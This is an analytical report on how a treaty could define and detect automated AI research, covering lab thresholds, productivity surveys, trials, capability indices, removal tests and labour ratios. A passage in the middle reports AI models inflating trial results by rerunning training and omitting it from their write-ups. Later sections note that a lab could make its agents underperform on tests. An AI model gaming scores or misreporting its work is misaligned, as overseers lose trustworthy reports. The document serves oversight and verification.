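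Anthropic treats a doubling as a sign of possible danger rather than the disaster itself. Its August 2026 report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the threshold a "potential early warning". The company worries most about effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, that is roughly 3 to 10 years of progress in one.

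Anthropic was still below the threshold by the report's estimate, though the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the September system card, Anthropic said this was because its most concrete tests had become too easy for the models and it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration. It also warned that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change. The public can't check any of this in detail because Anthropic redacted many of the indicators as sensitive.

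OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) sets a much higher threshold. At its "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, the company would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach this level either by being a superhuman research scientist or by causing "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". A lower level, "High", corresponds to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "High" describes staff productivity, which Anthropic ruled out as a reading of its own threshold.

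Critics object that the framework leaves the important terms of the Critical level undefined. Its only example of a generational improvement is the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, which would have to be "sped up to just 4 weeks" to meet the threshold. Since the threshold is a fifth of the original time, this implies that the step took 20 weeks. But Epoch AI lists o1 as released on 17 December 2024 and o3 on 16 April 2025, which is 17 weeks, and a fifth of that is 3.4. Counting from the first preview of o1 in September 2024 to the announcement of o3 that December gives about 14 weeks, and a fifth of that is 2.8. The one example therefore yields three different deadlines, and the framework gives no test for deciding whether a later pair of models is as far apart as o1 and o3.

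If "several months" means six, a lab moving at that speed would have made two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate before it met the condition. A state that waited for that signal before responding to a rival would probably be too late.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework has an acceleration level for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. A treaty would need to define "substantially" with a fixed number and specify the dates that "historical" covers.

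### From faster staff to faster progress

Most of the available evidence concerns how much AI helps individual people, and turning that into a pace of progress takes another step. Example Lab shows how much can go wrong there. Before automation, the tasks AI now does took 90% of staff time. Suppose those tasks now go 6 times faster and the other 10% take as long as ever. Work that used to take one hour now takes

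0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.25 hours,

so the same staff get through 4 times as much.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and Example Lab has no more chips than before. A common way to combine the two, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function, is to assume that

pace of progress varies as labour^*a* × compute^(1 − *a*)

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much labour matters compared with chips. With compute unchanged, the speedup is 4^*a*. The table gives the result for three values of *a*, along with the increase in labour output that would meet a twofold or fivefold threshold. The last column is the speedup if AI did its 90% of the work instantly.

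| Value of *a* | Speedup now | Labour output needed for a twofold pace | Labour output needed for a fivefold pace | Speedup if AI's tasks took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 10 times | 214 times | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 times | 25 times | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 times | 10 times | 5.0 |

With the same staff, tasks and chips, Example Lab is well short of a doubling if *a* is 0.3, but passed it some time ago if *a* is 0.7.

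Nobody has a precise estimate of *a*. Labs have usually added researchers and chips together, so nobody can tell from their records what either would have done alone. A clean test would hold a lab's chips fixed for a year or two while changing the size of its staff, but no company has a commercial reason to run one. There may also be no single value, because labour probably matters more in work that needs only small experiments than in work where every idea must be tested in a huge training run.

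The formula's form could also be wrong. It lets extra labour make up for scarce chips without limit, whereas in a real lab thousands of additional researchers might have to wait for machines. It could also understate the effect of AI if agents became good enough at choosing experiments to get more out of the same chips.

The last column of the table comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that hasn't been sped up limits the pace of the whole. The 10% of the work that AI doesn't speed up caps Example Lab's labour output at ten times its old level. With *a* at 0.3, even a tenfold increase would give a speedup just below 2, so the lab couldn't double its pace until AI sped up the remaining tasks as well. Anthropic has seen the same effect. As its engineers produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and staff now produce more ideas and tools than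 the company can pursue.

The measured speedup also depends on how chips are counted. Example Lab runs research agents on 20,000 of its 200,000 chips. If it would otherwise have used all 200,000 for experiments and training, the agents reduce the compute in the formula by a tenth. At *a* = 0.5, the speedup drops from 2 to about 1.9 (2 × 0.9^0.5), just under a doubling threshold. Comparing the lab with its own past can instead count the effect of extra chips as a speedup from AI. If the lab had quadrupled its chips since the baseline years and AI had contributed nothing, the formula would still give a doubling at *a* = 0.5.

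### Asking the researchers

The simplest way to estimate the labour multiple is to ask the people who do the work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much output, the same as the figure invented for Example Lab.

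Restricting the question to projects people would have done anyway was sensible. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building exploratory tools and doing long-postponed cleanup, and counting all the human labor those jobs would have required would exaggerate the benefit. Even with this restriction, Anthropic expected the true figure for March to be somewhat lower than 4, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and developers are known to overestimate how much AI helps them.

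An earlier Anthropic survey, which the company relied on in its February 2026 risk report, had more basic problems. In a review published that May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers, and it wanted Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had only the evidence in the original report.

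Surveys would be even less reliable under a treaty. Anthropic's respondents had little to lose by answering 4. If an answer above some number could stop their research or make their data centre a target, staff would have a strong reason to give a lower one. A foreign inspector could repeat the interviews but couldn't know how much the same people would have done without AI.

Kwa, whose forecast of task automation appeared earlier, has built a model to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers from the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. The rise in code is hard to interpret. If researchers used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and every project needed a fixed amount of code, then even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of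 code. An eightfold rise would mean that AI has sped up the other half of their work as well, or that people now write far more code for each project. Research would have sped up a lot in the first case, but perhaps hardly at all in the second.

### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure AI's effect on speed without relying on anyone's opinion. METR ran one between February and June 2025. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

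Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result can't be used to estimate the present speedup. It is still the best reason to doubt what people report about their own productivity.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times, and the new ones took 4% less, a speedup of about 1.04 times. Both confidence intervals included no effect and a slight slowdown.

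METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low because developers were avoiding work without AI. A growing number wouldn't join a study that made them do half their work without it. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

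If developers hold back a few tasks from a trial, it can miss nearly all of the speedup from AI. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. Doing all ten takes 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer submits only the nine, the trial will show no speedup.

Developers also often worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long either task had taken. Some chose different kinds of work when they had agents, or worked to a different standard. METR has considered running shorter and better-paid experiments, giving participants fixed tasks they can't choose, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last would keep developers from holding back particular tasks but make recruitment even harder.

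A treaty could require each laboratory to keep a few researchers working without AI for part of the year, as a baseline. Example Lab might pick 50 of its 1,000 researchers at random to work without AI for a month each year, while inspectors compared their results with everyone else's. The selection would have to be random, because a lab that wanted its measured speedup to be low would otherwise put its best people in the group without AI. The comparison would still become less reliable over time, because people lose skills they don't use, and a codebase that agents have written for other agents may be nearly impossible to work on by hand. At best the inspectors would learn the labour multiple of 4, and they would still need a value for *a*.

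### Trends in what the models can do

The remaining approach measures the models rather than the staff. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into a single score. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. A faster rise in the best score would be a sign that progress had accelerated.

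AI progress has already sped up once without AI doing the research. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, while models without that ability have gained only 6. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. If a treaty had set its threshold at twice the earlier pace, with no condition about the cause, a better training method found by people could have triggered it.

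A rival might think that a good outcome. If it fears falling behind, it has the same problem whether its competitor's researchers or their agents made the breakthrough. The cause matters mainly for what happens next, since automated research could speed up further research in a way that a single human discovery would not. But if the threshold depends on the cause, the governments have to agree on what caused the progress as well as its rate, and most of the evidence about the cause is inside the laboratory.

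Anthropic has its own version of the index, based on internal benchmark results. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was clearly above the company's old trend, but the size of the change depended on where the new trend line started. Starting it at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a pace 1.86 times the old one, and starting it at the next Opus model gave 4.28 times. By September, Anthropic had concluded from newer models that Mythos Preview was probably a one-time jump, after which progress continued from a higher level at about the earlier rate. Epoch AI's public index had shown no acceleration as of August.

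METR came to a different view two months later, after examining Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to Globaia's summary of METR's 5 November report, scores on Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by about 29 a year since. The later pace is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's slope was higher than Anthropic's latest published one mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. When METR added models from other laboratories, the ratio fell to 1.4. This lower ratio could be more accurate if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, or too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks.

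METR also drew on interviews and internal data, and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which fits 2^0.8.

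Two governments could quote the same assessment accurately and disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. A government that wanted to say it has could point out that the pace has about doubled, that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase, and that METR's baseline years already included some help from AI. A government that wanted to say it hasn't could cite the figure of 1.4, the low end of METR's range, or the restriction to well-specified tasks. Neither government could see the redacted evidence behind the assessment.

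These figures give a rough estimate of *a*. If AI multiplied the staff's output by 4 and the pace of progress by 1.7, *a* is about 0.38. But the poll was seven months older than METR's estimate, and people tended to overrate themselves. If the true labour multiple were 2.5, *a* would be about 0.58. At Example Lab, the first value would give a speedup of 1.7, which is below a doubling, and the second would give 2.2, which is above it.

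Another possible index is compute efficiency, or how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard. It separates progress in algorithms from the purchase of more chips. But estimates of its past trend are too imprecise to set a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency in the first stage of training language models doubled every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% range). A lab could triple its pace and remain inside that range. Much recent progress has also come from later stages of training, where efficiency is even harder to measure.

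### How soon a rival would notice

A foreign government can calculate an index by testing publicly available models, an advantage over the surveys and trials. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, according to Globaia. If the frontier had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, it would have been at about 168, so the new model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. That might be the start of faster progress or another single jump.

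One model's score can't show whether progress has sped up, because the scores are uncertain. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 at 162 on its own index, with a 95% interval from 158 to 169, so the top of the interval is 7 points above the estimate. If a lab doubled its pace from 14 points a year to 28, it would take six months to get 7 points above the old trend. At five times the old pace, it would take about six or seven weeks, but by then the lab would have made more than half a year's progress at the old pace.

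A rival would also see only the models a company chose to release. In August Anthropic disclosed two internal models that it had no plans to make public, the better of which was somewhat more capable than anything it sold. A laboratory that wanted to hide an acceleration could keep its best models for its own research and release weaker ones on the old schedule. The public index would then show steady progress when other states most needed to know about the acceleration. A threshold based on the pace of progress therefore has to count internal models, and inspectors would have to test them before the company made their existence public.

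## Testing whether research would continue without the staff

A laboratory's speed doesn't show how much it still depends on its staff. Example Lab could double its speed while people made every important decision, or return to its old speed after they had all left. To find out whether its research is *fully* automated, two governments would have to estimate what would happen if the staff left, and a definition based on that estimate is called a removal test.

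Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and now works at METR, included such a test in a set of forecasts in January 2026. She defined AI R&D as fully or nearly fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2026. She thought that progress without the staff would "basically grind to a halt" at the time she was writing.

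### What the percentage means

The formula is simple:

slowdown = 1 − (pace without the staff ÷ pace with the staff)

Cotra calls 25% "pretty arbitrary", and a later post in Planned Obsolescence places it on a scale with farming at one end and chess at the other. If every farm worker stopped, the machines would stand idle and output would fall by 100%. Without the machines, yields would drop by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because farming needs both workers and machines. In chess, a human partner only makes the computer play worse. Cotra names adequacy, parity and supremacy as milestones along the scale.

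Suppose Example Lab's agents, working alone, would go at 1.2 times the pace its staff could manage without AI. Staff and agents together give the lab a speedup of 2, so losing the staff would slow it by 40% (1 − 1.2 ÷ 2).

| Milestone | Condition | Example Lab (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI alone makes some progress | Reached, at a pace of 1.2 |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the staff | Reached, at 50% against 40% |
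| Cotra's full automation | Losing the staff would slow progress by less than 25% | Not reached, because the agents alone would need a pace above 1.5 |
| Supremacy | Progress would be faster without the staff | Not reached, because the agents alone would need a pace above 2 |

Example Lab is therefore not fully automated, although AI does 90% of its types of task. People still do the other six types, which determine how the company uses most of its experimental computing power, and the agents would presumably choose worse experiments than the staff do.

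A removal test has two advantages over the speedup measure. It needs no human-only baseline, because both paces in the formula include AI and the baseline cancels out. It is also hard to evade by keeping staff on in name only, because removing them wouldn't slow research.

But nobody has observed the pace without the staff either, because no leading laboratory has dismissed its researchers to test it. Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to AI that could only just manage it. If one analyst guessed that Example Lab's agents would reach 1.2 alone and another guessed 1.6, the first would calculate a slowdown of 40% and the second 20%, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

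Cotra acknowledges that much of her wording could be more precise. A treaty would need to specify how long the staff are gone, because agents could carry on for a while with goals that people had already set. In early 2026 she expected them to get stuck within weeks, so a test lasting a few days might have missed the problem. A treaty would also have to specify how many chips could be used by the giant teams of agents that replace the researchers in her thought experiment. It would have to cover every large laboratory, since two governments might not agree on which company was "in the lead".

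### Thresholds for replacing staff

AI companies have written similar thresholds, but theirs concern what a model could do rather than what would happen without the staff. In February 2026 Anthropic was still checking its models against an earlier threshold, for AI that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". A model that could do most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not meet this threshold unless it could also work reliably on long projects. Anthropic's current policy refers to the whole research staff instead.

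The automation level in the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lies between the two. It describes AI that could fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists the level as not reached, according to an October review by the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026).

Which staff the AI replaces matters a lot. Junior researchers mostly work on problems that someone senior has chosen, so AI could replace all of them at Example Lab and leave the company just as dependent on the rest of its staff. An entry-level threshold is therefore better as an early warning than as a definition of full automation. Google DeepMind's condition about cost would be a mistake in a treaty, because a government in a race might pay ten times the price of a human team.

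Job titles are also open to interpretation. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". FutureSearch put the chance that this met the milestone at 43%, mainly because it doubted whether the system was "autonomous".

### Sixteen opinions about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic had expected to use benchmarks to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its entry-level threshold, but the model scored too high on them. The company relied instead on its general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

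Five of them first chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this was weak evidence. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even 16 such answers would have been compatible with a risk of 1% or 49%. The survey's opening line told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. It therefore could not catch anyone who had misread the question and chosen "unlikely" by mistake, and corrections could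 only make the model look less capable. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, didn't expect the model to be dangerous, but he saw a clear risk of groupthink and social pressure in asking a company's own employees.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied little on the survey. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. A rival state would have neither kind of evidence about a model that a company kept for internal use. Anthropic could also veto publication of METR's review. Anthropic removed nothing, but a foreign government would be unlikely to accept an inspection on those terms.

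METR raised a more basic objection, which applies to every removal test. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because its model couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results, even if people still set the overall direction.

Under the formula, a laboratory that AI speeds up greatly can fail the test while one that AI barely helps passes. Suppose one laboratory works at ten times its human-only pace, and its agents alone would manage seven times. Losing the staff would slow it by 30%, too much for it to count as fully automated. A second laboratory works at 1.1 times its human-only pace and would manage 0.9 times without the staff. That is a slowdown of 18%, small enough for it to count. A rival has far more to fear from the first laboratory, so a treaty that used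 a removal test would also need a speedup threshold.

### Trials of AI working alone

Researchers can test this without asking for opinions by giving AI a research problem and keeping people out of the work. Anthropic did this with the safety project mentioned earlier, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Its agents closed 97% of the gap between what the weak supervisor could do by itself and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers, while two people closed 23%. If the weak supervisor scored 60 points and the strong model 80, for example, the people would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

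The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a week, and used roughly $18,000 of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged that the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Agents did much worse when measured against a finished piece of human research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI trial in which two models had to invent a training method for language models. The trial compared their methods with a recent human technique that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a more generous reading,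 Sol's figure was 35%, but its method made training much slower.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them and Sol's left them out. Epoch AI then tried newer models that seemed to have learned the human technique in training, and gave Fable 5 the original paper. None of them matched the paper's score. The models therefore had trouble both thinking of the idea and carrying it out.

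These two trials used different human baselines. What two people can do in a week on an open problem is easier to beat than a publishable method. A treaty that compared AI with "human researchers" would have to specify which researchers and how much time they had.

The third trial had no score for the agents to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model has seen before. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results from 1 to 6, as they would for a leading conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both rejections.

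The agents were good engineers. They repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed help with only one software bug, though 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But they showed poor judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests, and when AI reviewers criticised the work, they added caveats instead of changing course. By the end, they had spent less than half of their budget for running the models.

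Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions and knew that AI had written the work. Two of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI research will take off explosively, and they acknowledged in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their position could have influenced the study. But in a repeat of the test, a different model with different scaffolding failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions like these. If most of it comes from improving a known score, the Anthropic trial may be the better guide.

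Models' research judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in late 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Because every case involved a human mistake, this doesn't mean that the model was the better researcher overall.

Replacing staff has also proved difficult in ordinary office research. Epoch AI gave models some of its regular tasks, such as planning research projects and making graphics, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. The best two models averaged 65% in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard.

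All these results will date quickly, so a treaty couldn't rely on a trial from the previous year. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### A trial period without staff

Sending all 1,000 researchers home for three months would reduce Example Lab's progress that quarter by 40%, and no company would agree to that. A smaller trial might be acceptable. The lab could let agents run a research programme on 10,000 of its 200,000 chips for three months with no staff involved. A second programme would have another 10,000 chips, the same agents and 50 researchers picked at random. If the programme with researchers improved a test model by 10 points and the one without them by 6, inspectors would have measured a slowdown of 40%.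 The trial would reduce the lab's progress that quarter by about 2%.

Random variation could easily hide the difference between a 20% slowdown and a 30% slowdown, so the lab might have to run several pairs of programmes. The test would also miss the largest training runs, which wouldn't fit on 10,000 chips. Human judgement may matter most in those runs because mistakes are so expensive. Inspectors would have to score the results themselves, given what the agents in Epoch AI's trial wrote about their own work.

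A company close to the threshold would want its agents to do badly on this test. In the published trials, the organisers wanted to see the agents' best work, and Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by a day. A company could get a poor result by using worse scaffolding. On one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. The treaty would have to require the company to run the test with the software its own researchers use, and inspectors would need enough access to check that it had.

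A successful trial would also create, on a small scale, what the treaty is meant to prevent. The chips would need to be isolated from the rest of the company, and the parties would have to agree beforehand on what to do with any model the agents built.

Inspectors could avoid some of this by copying the method of Kirgis and colleagues. They would give the agents questions that the lab's staff had answered in unpublished work, then compare the agents' answers with the staff's. This would be cheaper and safer, and research could continue as normal. But the inspectors would have to read that work, and they would not learn whether the agents could have chosen the questions without the staff.

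## Comparing AI labour with human labour

A labour ratio divides the amount of AI research labour in a laboratory by the amount of human research labour. Counting workers is much quicker than running a research programme without its staff, which takes months, and companies already keep many of the records the ratio requires. The ratio is also close to Hendrycks's example of "a fleet of thousands of AIs", which is a rough headcount of AI workers. But a treaty would have to specify the unit of labour, because the same laboratory can have a ratio of 8,000 to 1 in one unit and 1 to 2 in another.

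### The choice of unit

Suppose Example Lab, an invented company with 1,000 staff, runs two agents on each of its 20,000 research-agent chips. It then has 40,000 agents, or 40 for each member of staff. The agents work 24 hours a day and the staff work 8, so the ratio by hours is 120 to 1. But the company's labour output is only 4 times what the staff would produce without AI. If the staff get credit for what they would have produced anyway and the agents get credit for the rest, the ratio by output is 3 to 1.

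The table adds three more units, again with invented figures. An agent writes 2 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and produce) a day, and a person writes the equivalent of 10,000. A chip costs $20,000 a year and an employee $800,000. The code figures are the same as before.

| Unit | Agents | Staff | Labour ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running | 40,000 | 1,000 | 40 to 1 |
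| Hours worked in a day | 960,000 | 8,000 | 120 to 1 |
| Tokens written in a day | 80 billion | 10 million | 8,000 to 1 |
| Lines of code merged in a month | 900,000 | 40,000 | 22.5 to 1 |
| Research output (1 = staff without AI) | 3 | 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Money spent in a year | $400 million | $800 million | 1 to 2 |

A treaty clause about "a fleet of thousands" would cover Example Lab whether the fleet is counted in copies or in hours. The clause sets no minimum output, so it would also cover 40,000 agents that achieved nothing.

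Copies are hard to count because several can work as one team. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the model could use up to 64 subagents, or agents that the main one assigns work to. If Example Lab's 40,000 copies worked in teams of 65, including the main agent, they would form about 615 teams, which is fewer than the lab's staff and no longer "thousands".

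The parties would also have to define how to count hours. The ratio rises from 120 to 168 when measured over a whole week, because the agents work through the weekend. An agent may spend most of an hour waiting for an experiment to finish, and the parties would have to agree whether to count that time. Faster chips let an agent do the same work in fewer hours, so the ratio could fall as the agents got better.

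Tokens are a worse measure, because a model that reasons at length uses many more of them to reach the same answer, and developers split text into tokens in different ways. A ratio based on spending changes with prices. If chip prices halved, Example Lab's ratio of AI to human spending would drop from 1:2 to 1:4 with no change in the work.

Output is the unit closest to what a rival fears, but using it requires an estimate of what the staff would do without AI and a rule for dividing the credit. Example Lab gets through as much work as 4,000 people would without AI, and AI does the kinds of task that used to take 90% of staff time. An analyst could therefore credit the agents with 3,600 people's work and the staff with 400, a ratio of 9 to 1. Neither this ratio nor 3 to 1 is wrong, but 9 to 1 leaves out the time people spend directing the agents, and 3 to 1 doesn't reflect that the staff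 no longer do most of their old tasks themselves.

Drafters could avoid measuring output every month by agreeing on an exchange rate, much as START's negotiators agreed on how many warheads to count for each bomber. At Example Lab, 960,000 agent-hours produce what people would produce in 24,000 hours, so 40 agent-hours are worth one human hour. Inspectors could count the agents' hours and divide by 40. But if the next model needed only 20 agent-hours for the same work, the real ratio of AI labour to human labour would rise to 6 to 1 while the official ratio stayed at 3 to 1. The parties would need new trials and a new agreement for every important model.

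A ratio also doesn't reflect size. Five people running 200 agents have the same 40 to 1 ratio as Example Lab, so a threshold based on a ratio would need a minimum size, such as the minimum computing power suggested earlier.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation had used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour in mid-August. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, changed the unit from labour to output, writing that the agents were producing "more than three days of research output" for each day that people worked.

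OpenAI measured how long its agents ran and expressed the total in standard eight-hour days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this measures runtime, not productivity in human terms. The total comes to 24.8 hours of agent time for each human workday, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Kahn's version is correct only if an agent achieves as much in an hour as a researcher does. It might achieve much less, or much more if it is writing routine code.

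The confusion would matter in a treaty. OpenAI's 3.1 looks almost the same as Example Lab's 3 to 1, but the comparable figure for Example Lab is 120 to 1, nearly 40 times as high.

OpenAI's ratio is probably lower than it would be under a treaty's definitions. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its data leave out some use of agents. Over six months, people stepped in to help the agents at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

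The ratio of the agents' total runtime to the staff's working time was still below 1 to 1 before June 2026, and it roughly tripled over the summer. A threshold of 10 to 1 by hours might have seemed remote in May but close by the end of the year.

OpenAI also reported that the median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The average must be above $900, because the top tenth of researchers adds at least $700 to it and the next four tenths at least $240. A clause on "spending per researcher" would have to specify whether it means the average or the median, and which prices to use. OpenAI valued the agents' work at what it charges customers, which may differ a good deal from what the work costs the company.

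### An engineer for every researcher

OpenAI's "High" threshold is also a kind of labour ratio. A model meets it when its impact is comparable to giving every researcher of 2024 a mid-career engineer as an assistant, which amounts to one engineer's worth of AI labour per researcher, measured by output.

A threshold could require a model to help OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them an engineer would have in 2024. This comparison is easy to picture, which would help in a negotiation. But an assistant might double the output of someone who writes code all day and barely help someone who is deciding what to study. Nobody has measured the effect that a model would have to match, because OpenAI never gave all its researchers an engineer in 2024.

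OpenAI judges whether a model has reached its "High" level of AI self-improvement mainly by testing the model. Its tests for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, included writing code for OpenAI's own chips and speeding up the training of a small language model. OpenAI also tried the model on 41 real bugs from internal experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%), below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of "High". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, again includes evaluations for this level. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below that level.

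In August, OpenAI's agents were working three times as many hours as its staff, yet a stronger model released the following month still fell short on the debugging test. If that test is a fair guide, 3.1 agent-workdays were worth less to a researcher than one day of a good engineer's help, which is far from three days of research output. But the test may be a poor guide, because a model could fail it even if thousands of its copies did most of a company's routine work.

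Reaching "High" requires OpenAI to tighten its security but not to slow its research. A treaty that used the same definition with heavier consequences would have to specify how much the engineer contributes, probably as a multiple of the researcher's own output.

### Headcount, time and spending

Chan and colleagues propose several indicators that a company could report without deciding what an hour of an agent's work is worth. Three are meant to detect automation through its effects on staff and budget.

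Chan and colleagues would count researchers by team and seniority, leaving out product and business staff. A fall in this count could mean that AI is doing the researchers' work, but companies also shrink when they lose funding or change strategy. If 200 people left Example Lab during a hiring freeze, its ratio by copies would rise from 40 to 50 even though its agents had not changed.

Headcount can also rise as automation advances. While some tasks still require people, AI makes each person who does them more valuable. Example Lab gets 4 times as much from each researcher as it would without AI, which is a good reason to hire more if it has enough chips for them to use. Chan and colleagues therefore think that headcount could stay high or grow until AI takes over the last tasks that delay the rest. A rival that used headcount to judge Example Lab's progress might see steady hiring almost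 until full automation.

They also suggest tracking how unevenly researchers perform, because good AI tools may widen the gap between those who use them well and those who don't. Salaries or computing budgets could serve as proxies for performance. In OpenAI's figures, spending on agents at the 90th percentile is nearly twelve times the median, though heavy use doesn't necessarily mean better research.

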